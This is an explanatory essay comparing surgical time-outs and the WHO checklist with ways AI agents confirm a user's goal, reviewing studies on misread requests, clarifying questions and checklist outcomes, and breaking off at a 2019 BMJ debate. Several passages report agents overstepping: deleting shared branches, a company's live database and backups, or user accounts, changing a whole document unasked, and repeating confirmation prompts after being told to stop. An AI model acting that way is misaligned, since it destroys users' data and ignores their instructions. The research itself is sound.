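# Asking AI agents to confirm the goal before they start, judged by the evidence on surgical time-outs

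## What is a surgical time-out, and what is its counterpart for an AI agent?

A surgical time-out is a short pause just before the first incision, in which the operating team confirms aloud who the patient is, which operation they need and where on the body it will be done. Hospitals introduced it to prevent wrong-site surgery, which in the narrow sense means operating on the wrong side or body part. Wider counts also include operating on the wrong patient or performing the wrong operation.

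An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, with little supervision between steps. Like a surgical team, an agent can do competent work on the wrong thing. It misreads a goal when it sets out to do something other than what the user wanted. To catch this early, the agent can state the goal or plan as it understands it before it starts, and the user can accept or correct that statement. This confirmation of intent is an agent's closest equivalent to a surgical time-out.

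### How the time-out arose

In 1995 a surgical team at a Florida hospital amputated a patient's wrong leg, and the case became national news. O'Leary (2004), who then headed the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, describes its response in *The Universal Protocol*. The amputation became the first entry in the Commission's database of serious events. The Commission received several more reports over the next three years, and in 1998 it sent out an alert that already contained all the steps of its later programme: verify the intended operation, mark the site on the patient's body, and hold a "time out" in the operating room. Reports of wrong-site surgery then rose. By 2001 the database held well over 100 cases, including 14 operations on the wrong patient, and two of those patients had died. The Commission sent a second alert, but it had little effect.

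So the Commission turned its advice into requirements. It included the measures in its safety goals for 2003 and held a summit on 9 May of that year. APSF's *Wrong Site Surgery Summit Plans Universal Protocol* (2003) reports that more than 50 participants discussed root causes and obstacles and picked out five areas, including "physician buy-in". More than 50 professional organisations endorsed the Universal Protocol, which took effect in July 2004. A hospital that repeatedly fails to comply can lose its accreditation. By that autumn the database had passed 300 cases, and O'Leary could not tell whether teams were making more errors or only reporting more of them.

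These errors are rare and often simple. PSNet's *Wrong-Site, Wrong-Procedure, and Wrong-Patient Surgery* (2019), a primer from a US government health agency, puts them at about one in 112,000 operating room procedures, or one per hospital every five to ten years. In one of its cases, a surgeon removed the right side of a patient's vulva although the cancer was on the left. In another, a patient underwent a heart procedure meant for somebody with a similar surname. Investigators repeatedly found poor communication among the causes, so the remedy was a conversation. Marking the skin was not enough by itself, and in Britain there was some confusion over whether the mark showed where to operate or what to avoid.

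### The Universal Protocol and the WHO checklist

The time-out is the last of the Universal Protocol's three steps. In the first, verification, staff collect the medical history, the signed consent form, the anaesthetist's assessment, labelled scans and test results, and any blood, implants or equipment the operation needs, and check that all of it matches the patient. *National Patient Safety Goals* (2024), the Commission's rules for outpatient care, suggests doing this at several points, from the day of scheduling to the patient's arrival at the procedure room, preferably while the patient can take part. Staff must settle any discrepancy before the procedure starts.

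Next, the person who will operate marks the site whenever a surgeon could choose the wrong one, such as the wrong limb, finger or level of the spine. In limited cases, a qualified deputy who will also be present may mark it instead. The mark has to stay visible after staff have cleaned and draped the skin.

The time-out comes next, immediately before the incision. A designated team member starts it, and everyone who will take part in the procedure from the beginning joins in. They must agree on at least the patient's identity, the site and the procedure. The hospital then documents that the time-out took place. All three steps remain in the Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), which have applied to US hospitals since January 2026.

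The World Health Organization (WHO) included the time-out in a longer procedure, the Surgical Safety Checklist. The checklist came out of a worldwide campaign for safer surgery that WHO ran in 2007–2008, described in its *Guidelines for Safe Surgery*. It is a single page in three parts, which WHO (2009) explained in an implementation manual. Before anaesthesia, a coordinator confirms identity, site, procedure and consent with the patient, checks the mark on the surgical site, and reviews allergies, breathing risks and likely blood loss with the anaesthetist. Before the incision, the team holds the time-out. Before the patient leaves the room, the nurse confirms which operation the team performed, that the counts of instruments, sponges and needles are complete, and that the specimens are labelled correctly; the team then discusses recovery. WHO linked the checklist to fewer deaths and complications,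 but researchers still dispute this finding.

The patient can normally answer questions only in the first part, because they are asleep by the second. Some clinicians therefore want the time-out before anaesthesia, and the Commission's outpatient rules allow a hospital to move it to that point or hold an extra one.

### One time-out, line by line

WHO's example is a patient having a hernia repaired in the right groin. The patient is under anaesthesia and the surgeon is ready to cut. The checklist coordinator, often the circulating nurse (who moves around the room and does not handle the sterile instruments), asks everyone to stop. Anyone new to the team gives their name and role.

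The next question matters most for preventing wrong-site surgery. In the WHO script, the nurse asks, "Does everyone agree that this is patient X", then names the operation and the side. The surgeon, the anaesthetist and the nurse must each agree explicitly and individually. The team checks these details mainly against the signed consent form, which records what the patient agreed to. In some hospitals the surgeon leads this part and reads the name, date of birth, operation and side from the form, while the others listen for anything that conflicts with what they know.

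The remaining lines cover other risks. The coordinator asks whether the patient has had preventive antibiotics within the last 60 minutes. If not, and the operation calls for them, the anaesthetist gives them now. The surgeon names any critical or unusual steps, the expected duration and the expected blood loss. The anaesthetist raises any concerns about this particular patient. The nurse confirms that the instruments are sterile and reports any equipment problems. Finally, the coordinator asks whether the surgeon needs scans and, if so, checks that they are on display.

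Now suppose the anaesthetist's notes give the left side. The team would have to delay the incision and go back to the consent form, the mark on the skin and any scans. *Mark the site and take time out before surgery begins* reproduces the protocol's original wording, which has the team work in a "fail-safe" mode, meaning that the procedure does not start until they have resolved every question or concern. The coordinator has the authority to delay the operation, and WHO wants the coordinator to use it, though it warns that this may irritate colleagues and advises hospitals to choose the person carefully. Missing scans are a partial exception, since the surgeon may decide to go ahead without them.

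### Four ways for an agent to consult its user

Most current agents are large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, connected to tools. The premise behind them, according to *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), is that a programmer no longer has to define each action in advance, because the system can combine and execute tasks by itself. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, also describes agents that make and carry out their own plans with less human direction. The user types a sentence or two and the agent fills in the rest, so it can easily misread the goal. An agent can consult its user about the goal in four ways.

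A clarifying question asks about something the request leaves undecided. Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, presents one to four multiple-choice questions at a time, each with two to four options. It pauses work until it receives the answers, and developers can add a free-text field.

A restated goal is a sentence in which the agent says how it understood the request, so that the user can confirm or correct it. The closest published design advice is Microsoft's *Pattern 10A*, which recommends that a system ask a question such as "Did you mean…?" before acting on an interpretation it is unsure of.

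In plan approval, the agent writes a plan, which the user accepts, edits or rejects before work starts. Claude Code has a plan mode in which the agent reads files and drafts a plan but normally cannot edit the user's code. Anthropic says the user can then approve the plan and let the agent work, approve it but review every edit, or send it back with comments. xAI's *Plan Mode* works similarly. xAI recommends it for unclear requirements and far-reaching changes, and advises users to skip it for obvious fixes.

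A permission prompt appears during the task and concerns one action, such as running a command or deleting a file. The user can allow the action, refuse it, or allow it and all later actions of the same kind. Users see far fewer of these prompts in recent versions of Claude Code, because interactive sessions start by default in a mode where a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place. This mode also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions.

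Restated goals and plan approval are both forms of confirmation of intent. A developer can have the agent state its goal or plan every time, even when it has noticed nothing unclear, just as a surgical team holds a time-out before operations that nobody is worried about. An agent asks a clarifying question only when it notices that something is unclear, so Microsoft recommends its pattern for such questions only for systems that can estimate their own uncertainty, with no interruption when confidence is high.

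### An example: "clean up the old customer records"

Suppose a sales manager gives an agent this instruction. She could want it to archive the records by moving them from the daily list into storage, to delete them, or, if staff have entered the same customers several times, to merge the duplicates. "Old" is also ambiguous, since it might refer to the date of the record or the date of the customer's last order. Suppose she wants the records archived, but the agent plans to delete them.

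With a clarifying question, the agent would ask her whether to archive, delete or merge. She would choose archive, which would correct the misreading. But an agent that has already settled on deletion may see no reason to ask.

With a restated goal, she would see something like "You want me to permanently delete all customers who have not ordered since January 2022. Is that right?" This message contains both the one-word error and the agent's guess about what "old" means, but she has to notice them.

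A plan would list several steps: find the customers with no order since January 2022, save a list of their names, remove them and their invoices from the database, and report how many were removed. She can cross out the third step or rewrite it. She also learns from the plan that the invoices would be removed, which the one-sentence version left out, but she has to read more before she reaches the problem.

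The permission prompt would reach her last, when the agent is already at work. It would show a database command that deletes every row of the customer table with a last order before a certain date, and she would have to allow or refuse it. She could still stop the deletion, but she would have to understand the command without being shown what the agent thought she wanted.

### A working version: NVIDIA's clarifier

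Products can combine these forms. NVIDIA's *Clarifier Agent* describes a component of AI-Q, the company's research assistant, that consults the user before a long research job. NVIDIA includes this step because deep research takes a lot of time and computing power, and a badly scoped job wastes both. With plan approval switched on, the procedure runs as follows.

1. The request goes to a language model, which may first search the web for context.
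2. The model returns a yes or no on whether it needs clarification and, if yes, a question.
3. The system shows the user the question, adds the answer to the conversation and runs the model again. After three questions it moves on, even if the model would ask more.
4. A model drafts a research plan, consisting of a title and a list of section headings.
5. The user approves the plan, rejects it or comments on it. The software matches the reply against lists of keywords: "ok" and "looks good" count as approval, "no" and "stop" as rejection. A comment leads to a new draft, which goes back to the user.
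6. The approved plan becomes part of the instructions for the agent that does the research.

NVIDIA's sample dialogue is about the economic impact of renewable energy in the G7 countries. Two questions narrow the subject to effects on GDP and jobs in Germany and Japan. The user reads the draft plan, asks for a section on policy, and approves the revised plan.

Two default settings weaken the check. Plan approval is off unless a developer turns it on, and the system approves the plan itself after ten rounds of comments. NVIDIA may also be dropping the step. It introduced plan approval in version 2.0.0, but its *Change Log* describes a candidate for version 2.2.0 whose research process has none. The latest stable release is still 2.1.0. A revised edition of NVIDIA's *Clarifier Agent* says the newer design asks questions only when a request is ambiguous, then goes straight to the research.

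### The two procedures side by side

| | Surgical time-out | Confirmation of intent |
|---|---|---|
| What is checked | Patient, site and procedure | The goal or plan, as the agent states it |
| Against what record | The signed consent form, the mark on the skin, the scans | The user's request, and the user's own knowledge of what he or she wanted |
| By whom | The surgeon, the anaesthetist, the nurses and anyone else taking part from the start | The user, usually alone |
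| When | Immediately before the incision, at every operation | Before work starts, for every task or only for some, depending on the product |
| On disagreement | The operation waits until the team has resolved the matter | The user corrects the statement and the agent revises its goal or plan |

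## How often do AI agents misread a request, and do they ask when they should?

Confirming the goal before a task takes the user's time, so it has to prevent enough mistakes to justify that time. The number it could prevent depends on how often agents misread requests and how often they already avoid misreading them by asking a clarifying question. There is a rough rate for wrong-site surgery, but none for misread goals in the ordinary use of AI agents. The nearest substitute is a count of how often programmers complained.

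### Complaints in 20,574 coding sessions

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected the public logs of 20,574 sessions in which programmers worked with agents such as Cursor and Claude Code, mostly between late 2024 and April 2026. They used a language model to find moments in each session when the programmer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A second pass discarded any case that the conversation did not support, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked a sample of 200 and judged about 93% genuine.

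In 27% of these cases, the agent had acted on a wrong interpretation of the request. That is about 4,300 misread goals, or roughly one per five sessions, although some sessions will contain several. The most common complaint, at 38%, was that the agent had broken an explicit instruction. This is mostly a different problem, because an agent can understand an instruction and still not follow it.

One in five is probably too low for these sessions, because a programmer who quietly fixes or discards the agent's work leaves no complaint to count. It is less clear whether the figure applies to other users or to current agents, since these programmers chose to publish their logs, they all used agents for coding, and complaints of all kinds became rarer per message over the period. The figure is good evidence that misread goals are common, but a poor estimate of the current rate.

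Most of the complaints were about small things. In about 90% of all cases the programmer lost only time and some trust in the agent, and the damage was hard to reverse in just 11 cases. Agents misread goals far more often than surgeons operate on the wrong site, but the typical result is far less serious. A check might therefore not be worthwhile before every coding task, even though it clearly is before every operation.

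### Why agents misread requests

Tang and colleagues attributed 44% of the misread requests to programmers leaving something important unspecified, which the agent then filled in with a plausible guess. The causes are less certain than the counts, because the model that assigned them agreed with human experts 72% of the time.

Sometimes a request is missing a detail. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident, adapted from its internal log, in which a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although the job could have belonged to somebody else.

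An agent can misread a request when a word has two meanings. In one session that Tang and colleagues examined, a developer asked, "could we paginate?" The agent built a page that loads more items as the user scrolls down. The developer had apparently wanted numbered pages or a "next" button, and had to ask how to get to the next page.

The scope of a request can also be unclear. Another user in Anthropic's log asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of a codebase. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

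Misreadings can do the most damage when the user leaves a constraint unstated. In one session studied by Tang and colleagues, a developer wanted help with passwordless login, and the agent made a configuration change that replaced the app's store of user accounts. According to the developer's furious messages, this destroyed existing users' data, and the agent then proposed changes that would have deleted the accounts again. The developer had apparently never said that the accounts must survive, presumably because it seemed too obvious to mention. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a second-hand account of a larger loss at PocketOS, which supplies software to car-rental businesses. Reportedly, an agent was working on a task in the test environment, but the instruction did not confine it there, and it deleted the company's live database and the backups.

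Finally, an agent can mistake a question for an instruction. A user preparing a presentation asked why slide 2 was showing in landscape format. Without answering, the agent assumed that landscape was a mistake and changed the format of the whole document. The user then had to say that the presentation should be landscape throughout. Anthropic instructs the model that reviews Claude Code's actions to treat "can we fix this?" as a question that does not authorise a change.

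Several of these cases could be read either as the agent misunderstanding the user or as it simply doing too much. Anthropic describes the deletion of the branches as both a misinterpreted instruction and overeagerness, meaning that the agent took more initiative than the user intended. Tang and colleagues labelled misread intent and overreach separately, and 39% of the overreach cases received both labels.

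The causes also differ in how noticeable their results are. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 48 computer tasks, such as setting folder permissions or transcribing audio, each written in seven versions. One version was complete. In each of the other six, the goal, the background information or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. For example, a request for an exact line count became a request for a suitable summary. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), for a total of 20,160 runs.

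When the goal was unclear, the share of tasks that agents completed fell by 57 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask and nobody answered. When the constraints were unclear, completion fell by only 2 points, but compliance with the intended constraints fell by 73. A job can therefore look finished even though the agent has broken a rule the user cared about. The 73-point drop doesn't measure carelessness, because agents can hardly follow rules they weren't given.

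Huang and colleagues then estimated how much the agents' own questions could have helped. For every run in which an agent had asked something, they substituted the result the same agent achieved with complete instructions. This recovered some of the unfinished work, but most of the broken constraints were still broken, probably because an agent with a clear way to finish the task doesn't stop to ask.

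### Do agents notice that a request is unclear?

To correct a misreading by asking, an agent has to notice that the request is unclear, ask a question that clears it up, and use the answer. Most of the evidence suggests that agents are worst at noticing.

Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, tested whether a model could infer goals that a user had left unstated. They generated 100 planning puzzles in each of five settings, such as stacking blocks or directing a planetary rover. In each puzzle, an imaginary user has two to six goals but has told a robot only some of them, because the user is mistaken about the robot's starting situation. The model received the stated goals, the actual starting situation, the user's mistaken version of it, and the user's plan, which contains hints about the missing goals. It then had to list everything the user wanted.

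None of the four models asked any questions. The prompt told them to name the goals, so answering straight away was natural, and all four were fairly small open models. But their guesses were not accurate enough to make questions unnecessary. Qwen3.5-27B, the strongest, listed all the goals and nothing extra in 12% to 52% of puzzles, depending on the setting. Gemma-4-26B did so in 4% to 31%.

In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) gave agents an explicit option to ask for clarification at any step. Five models, including GPT-5.1, bought products in a simulated web shop and did chores in a simulated house, with 100 tasks for each combination of model, setting and method. Matsnev made half the tasks vague by deleting details. A request for a black leather item lost both adjectives, and an instruction to put a mug in a particular place became "put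 a mug somewhere". If an agent asked about a vague task, it received the original wording.

In the simplest set-up, the agent rated its confidence in each action, and GPT-5.1 asked about only 9% of the vague shopping requests and 26% of the vague chores. Matsnev's method adds a second rating, from 0 to 1, of how much the request leaves open, and the agent must ask if that rating is 0.5 or more. With this method, GPT-5.1 asked about only 11% of the shopping requests but 48% of the chores. GLM-4.7, a Chinese model, improved much more, from 30% to 83% on shopping and from under 5% to 61% on chores.

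With the extra rating, average task success fell from 28.6% to 27.0% across all models and tests, including some without added vagueness. Matsnev found that agents sometimes spent so much of their reasoning on whether the request was vague that they neglected the task. The artificial vagueness also weakens the experiment, because a real shopper who leaves out the colour may not care about it.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows more clearly both when agents fail to ask a needed question and when they ask a needless one. It used 500 real bug reports that people had already checked for completeness. A language model shortened each one, leaving out most of the technical detail, such as code and error messages. The agent received either the full or the shortened report at random. Its instructions said either that it could ask if anything was unclear, that it should check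 carefully that it had all the information, or that asking questions was critical to success.

The table below shows the percentage of unclear requests and of clear requests on which an agent asked at least one question. An ideal agent would score 100% on unclear requests and 0% on clear ones. The Matsnev rows are for the method with the extra rating, and their last column is calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

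| Study | Agent and set-up | Asked when unclear | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vijayvargiya and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4, may ask | 56% | 8% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4, asking is critical | 82% | 3% |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5, may ask | 19% | 0% |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5, asking is critical | 90% | 36% |
| | Llama 3.1 70B, may ask | 43% | 46% |
| | Llama 3.1 70B, asking is critical | 94% | 93% |
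| | Qwen 3 Coder, any instruction | 0% | 0% |
| Matsnev | GPT-5.1, chores | 48% | 3% |
| | GPT-5.1, shopping | 11% | 26% |
| | GLM-4.7, shopping | 83% | 39% |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2, shopping | 70% | 58% |

Agents that ask more often don't always get better at telling unclear requests from clear ones. Llama 3.1 went from asking about nearly half of all bug reports to asking about nearly all of them, but it never distinguished the complete ones from the incomplete ones. With encouragement, Claude Sonnet 4 got better both at catching unclear reports and at avoiding needless questions. Claude Sonnet 3.5 caught far more of the unclear reports but also asked needless questions about over a third of the clear ones. In the web shop, GPT-5.1 asked more often about clear requests than about vague ones. Perhaps a detailed request is harder to match to a product, so the agent asks because it is stuck rather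 than because the request is unclear.

Needless questions also annoy people in practice. In some of the cases of broken instructions that Tang and colleagues found, a programmer had told the agent to stop asking for confirmation and it kept asking.

All the models in the table are now old, and training can improve an agent's ability to judge when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) describes one training method and reports that the trained agent asked for clarification on 86% of vague instructions. Across vague and clear instructions together, it chose correctly between asking and proceeding 84% of the time. This is a real improvement on most of the rows above, but the agent still didn't ask about roughly one in seven vague instructions.

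### What prompts an agent to ask

Agents notice some gaps in a request more readily than others, in a pattern users would not want. Ji and colleagues wrote 69 routine tasks for running software systems, such as deleting a temporary file or restarting a service. They worded each task in 32 ways, varying how clearly the request stated the action, how exactly it named the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. They ran the resulting 2,208 prompts on five combinations of model and harness. The agents worked without permission prompts but could stop and ask a question.

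The agents asked more often when the target was vaguer. Ji and colleagues suggest this is because the agent can see the possible targets and ask which one the user means. A vague intention gives it less to ask about, and questions became rarer again when the wording was vaguest. With Claude Code running Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of runs in which the agent asked fell from 63% to 50%.

Agents went ahead without asking almost as often when a mistake would have affected shared or live systems (64% of runs) as when it would have stayed contained (about 66%). So the fact that an agent didn't ask is only weak evidence that the stakes are low.

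Agents that guessed the target of a vague request usually made mistakes. Ji and colleagues found that when the agent acted, it did what the user intended and nothing more in 68% of runs if the request named the target exactly, and in 9% if it used the vaguest references, like "the old one". In 75% of the runs with the vaguest references, the agent changed something it should have left alone.

How often agents asked also depended heavily on the product. DeepSeek-V4 in the OpenCode harness asked in 1.7% of runs, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked in 44.5%. The difference comes partly from the model and partly from the harness, the software around it. One small OpenAI model asked in 32% of runs in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, but in only 11% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped with a plan or a trial run without asking anything. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier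 by offering it as a ready-made action. If so, developers could get existing models to ask more by changing the harness, although the results with Llama 3.1 suggest that some of the extra questions would be needless.

Most of the models were small, and the test removed safeguards that many companies have, so the error rates are not reliable forecasts. The finding about damage is more likely to generalise because it held for all five combinations.

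### Asking a useful question and using the answer

Agents do better when they are made to ask questions. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models on 100 software projects based on real freelance jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. Each project began with an incomplete request from the client. The agent could ask unlimited questions of a second model, which played the client and knew the full requirements, and a third model checked the replies for accuracy. The agent then had to build the software without further help. In a separate run from the same starting point, it answered test questions about what the client wanted.

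To measure how much the questions helped, Li and colleagues also ran two of the smaller models once without any client contact and once with the full requirements from the start.

| Projects that passed every test | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No contact with the client | 6% | 5% |
| After asking questions | 49% | 39% |
| Full requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

Asking therefore closed 62% of the gap for GPT-5.6 Luna and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash, a large benefit that still leaves a large shortfall. Misunderstood answers explain little of that shortfall. Of the initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained by the end of the conversation, the nine models got only about 3% to 6% wrong in the later test. It seems more likely that the agents never asked about some requirements, or asked too narrowly to get the whole answer. If so, the main difficulty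 is still noticing what needs clarifying, even for an agent told to clarify.

The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 87.5% on the questions about what the client wanted and delivered 67 of the 100 projects. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored about 84% and delivered 63 and 60. These models are much stronger than those in the older tests. But Li and colleagues had told them to clarify the important details, so the scores do not show how often the models would have asked on their own. The simulated client was also unusually helpful, with unlimited patience and a reviewer to correct its answers.

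Older models varied more in the quality of their questions. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues required models to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many shortened bug reports as full ones, while Llama 3.1 solved only 54% as many. Llama's questions tended to be too general, such as whether any workarounds existed. DeepSeek-V2 asked about details of the code that a user might well not know. The Claude Sonnet models read the code first, then asked roughly four questions about what they could not find there. Qwen 3 Coder asked roughly six and extracted slightly more information, but did not always use it. In some runs the user told it which files to change, but it searched for them anyway.

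A user's answers can even make a model's results worse. In a second experiment, Sikes and Sreedharan instructed their models to ask about the user's goals, had another language model answer as the user, and repeated the test. Gemma's share of fully correct lists in the block-stacking puzzles rose from 13% to 42%, but Qwen's share in the rover puzzles fell from 52% to 37%. The share of lists with at least one goal that the user did not have rose from 17% to 33% for Gemma and from 11% to 36% for Qwen. The simulated user caused some of these errors because it sometimes mixed false statements into otherwise correct answers, as a real user might.

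## Did surgical checklists reduce deaths and complications?

Agents often don't notice when they need to ask about the goal, so a routine check may catch more misunderstandings. Surgery has long had such a check, the time-out, which is one part of the WHO surgical checklist. Researchers have compared patients' outcomes with and without the checklist in several hundred thousand operations. Nearly all of these studies tested the whole checklist rather than the time-out alone, and they counted deaths and complications of every kind. Their results range from a near halving of deaths to no clear change.

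### The eight-hospital study

The belief that the checklist saves lives rests largely on one study, *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (2009). Haynes, Weiser and colleagues recorded outcomes for 3,733 patients aged 16 or over who had non-cardiac surgery at eight hospitals, in Toronto, Seattle, London, Auckland, Amman, New Delhi, Manila and rural Tanzania. They then told each hospital where its care fell short, helped it introduce the checklist over a week to a month, and followed another 3,955 patients. Deaths in hospital within 30 days fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

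These percentages are based on small numbers of deaths. Calculating from each hospital's rates gives about 58 deaths before the checklist and 31 after it. Most of the difference came from the four hospitals in poorer countries, where the death rate fell from 2.1% to 1.0%. In the four hospitals in richer countries, it fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, or from about 18 deaths to 11, which could easily be chance. Complications fell clearly in both groups.

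The study also had no comparison hospitals, so anything else that improved care during those months would look like an effect of the checklist. Haynes and colleagues kept the study under a year to limit this, and the mix of patients hardly changed. They were less able to rule out the Hawthorne effect, people's tendency to work better when they know somebody is studying them. Complications fell whether or not an observer was in the operating room, but the teams presumably knew about the study either way.

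Later figures from Auckland, one of the eight hospitals, are a reason for caution. Qaiser, Noman and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, summarise a comparison of about 20,000 patients there. Deaths within 90 days were 4% before the checklist and 3% after it, a difference that could be due to chance. After the checklist, patients spent on average one more day alive and out of hospital. But the hospital's outcomes improved from 2004 to 2013, both before and after it introduced the checklist, so patients would probably have gained some of that extra day without it.

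### Ontario made the checklist routine and little changed

In July 2010, Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. All the hospitals adopted one within about two years, so researchers could study its effects in ordinary use. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared two three-month periods at each of 101 hospitals, one ending three months before the hospital introduced its checklist and the other beginning three months after. There were 109,341 operations in the earlier periods and 106,370 in the later ones.

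Adjusted for differences between patients, the risk of death was 0.71% before hospitals introduced checklists and 0.65% after, and the risk of complications was 3.86% before and 3.82% after. Unplanned returns to the operating room became slightly less common, while deep vein blood clots and ventilator use became slightly more common. With so many outcomes, a few differences in both directions are to be expected. No hospital had a statistically significant change in deaths. Six had significantly fewer complications and three had significantly more.

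The odds ratio for death, which compares the odds of dying after the checklist was introduced with the odds before, was 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03). Because deaths were rare, this is almost the same as the ratio of the two risks. The best estimate is therefore a 9% fall in the risk of death, and the data are compatible with anything from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. Halving the risk would give a ratio of about 0.5, far below this interval.

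A fall of a fifth is still possible. At the earlier death rate, about 755 of the patients in the second period would have died, so a fall of that size would mean about 150 lives saved in three months. The study covered over 200,000 operations, which was enough to rule out the effect seen in the eight hospitals but not to distinguish a modest benefit from none. The interval also accounts only for chance. Surgical deaths tend to fall over time, so part of the 9% fall may have had nothing to do with the checklist.

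The conflict with the eight-hospital study is sharper for complications. Ontario's interval was 0.90 to 1.03, which makes a fall of more than a tenth unlikely, whereas Haynes and colleagues reported a fall of more than a third. One possible reason is that Urbach and colleagues counted complications from administrative records, which is less reliable than following patients directly, so they may have missed some improvement.

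*Effect of surgical safety checklists on pediatric surgical complications in Ontario* (O'Leary, Wijeysundera and Crawford, 2016) found no benefit for children either. It compared 28,772 operations at 116 hospitals in the year before public reporting began and the year after. Complications occurred in 4.08% of operations in the first year and 4.12% in the second (odds ratio 1.01, confidence interval 0.90 to 1.14). Only one child died in the two years, so the study can't show whether checklists affected deaths. It may also understate a benefit, because at least a few of Ontario's hospitals were already using a checklist in the first year.

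*Surgical Safety Checklists in Children's Surgery*, by Roybal, Tsao and colleagues, reports that Keystone Surgery, a checklist-based programme in Michigan, also did not reduce complications or 30-day deaths.

### A randomised trial in Norway

A randomised trial could in principle settle the matter, but researchers can't sensibly randomise individual patients, because a team that has used the checklist for one patient will still remember it when treating the next. A stepped-wedge trial avoids this problem by randomising when each group starts using the checklist. All groups begin without it, then adopt it one at a time, at intervals and in random order, and keep using it until the trial ends. Because some groups are using the checklist while others are still waiting, researchers can separate its effect from changes that reach every group at the same time.

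Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, ran such a trial in two Norwegian hospitals. The groups were five surgical specialties, which started using the checklist three to four weeks apart after a three-month baseline. Complications fell from 19.9% of 2,212 operations to 12.4% of 3,083. The later period includes 820 operations in which the team skipped some or all of the checklist. Without them, the rate is 11.5%, which is the figure usually quoted. The average hospital stay fell from 7.8 to 7.0 days.

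The death rate fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could be due to chance. Almost all of the fall came from the smaller hospital, where the rate dropped from 1.9% to 0.2%. At the larger hospital, it fell from 1.4% to 1.3%.

This is the best evidence that the checklist prevents complications, but it has weaknesses. Orthopaedics made up a third of the operations without the checklist and more than half of those with it, and orthopaedic patients had far fewer complications than heart and chest patients. Haugen and colleagues adjusted for specialty, urgency, the patient's health and the date, and the odds of a complication were still about half as high with the checklist. But they left out operations where staff skipped the checklist from that calculation. They also treated operations within a specialty as independent of one another, although the same surgeons and wards handle many of them. With only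 five groups, one department that happened to improve for other reasons could strongly affect the result, so it is less certain than the published interval suggests.

Nobody seems to have run another stepped-wedge randomised trial of the checklist soon after the Norwegian one, which Haugen (2020) still described as the only one in the world.

### Why completed checklists look better than they are

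In the Norwegian trial, about 15% of the operations with a skipped or partial checklist had complications, against 11.5% of those with a complete one. A Dutch study of deaths found a much larger difference. In *Effects of the Introduction of the WHO "Surgical Safety Checklist" on In-Hospital Mortality*, van Klei, Hoff and colleagues (2012) looked back at 25,513 adults at one hospital in Utrecht. The overall death rate fell only from 3.1% to 2.8%, as Fox News reported at the time, but Urbach and colleagues point out that the results varied widely with how much of the checklist was completed. Compared with patients treated before the checklist was introduced, those with a fully completed checklist had an odds ratio for death of 0.23, those with a partly completed one 1.16, and those with none 1.57.

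A checklist with no effect can produce the same pattern, so the pattern does not establish that the checklist works very well when teams use it properly. Suppose a hospital performs 8,000 planned operations with a 1% risk of death and 2,000 emergency operations with a 6% risk. Teams complete the checklist in three-quarters of the planned operations but in only a quarter of the emergencies, because they are in a hurry.

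| Invented example | Operations | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed, planned | 6,000 | 60 | 1.0% |
| Completed, emergency | 500 | 30 | 6.0% |
| **All completed** | **6,500** | **90** | **1.4%** |
| Not completed, planned | 2,000 | 20 | 1.0% |
| Not completed, emergency | 1,500 | 90 | 6.0% |
| **All not completed** | **3,500** | **110** | **3.1%** |

Patients with a completed checklist appear less than half as likely to die as other patients, although completing it changed nobody's risk. The hospital's overall death rate is 2.0%, the same as it would have been without the checklist. Compared with that rate, completed checklists seem to reduce deaths and uncompleted ones seem to increase them, as in Utrecht.

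Researchers can correct for urgency when the hospital records it, but they have more trouble correcting for how careful or well organised a team was that day. *Causal Analysis of World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation Quality* (Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues, 2019) examined 3,702 Norwegian operations from three of the specialties in the trial. When the team used all three parts of the checklist, 69% of patients received antibiotics before the incision. When it used none, 46% did. Before the checklist was introduced, the figure was 55%. The checklist itself can hardly explain why care was worse in operations that skipped it than in operations before it existed. The skipped operations probably involved different cases or different teams.

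An incomplete checklist can also be the result of a death or crisis rather than its cause. The third part of the checklist takes place at the end of the operation, so a team trying to save a patient may never reach it.

Comparing all patients before and after the checklist was introduced avoids this error, so Ontario's figures and the 12.4% from Norway deserve more weight than any result based only on operations where the checklist was completed.

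### The argument in the BMJ

In 2019 the BMJ, a British medical journal, published a debate titled *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* David Urbach, who led the Ontario study, and Justin Dimick, a surgeon at the University of Michigan, argued that it was. Alex Haynes, who led the eight-hospital study, and his co-author Atul Gawande disagreed.

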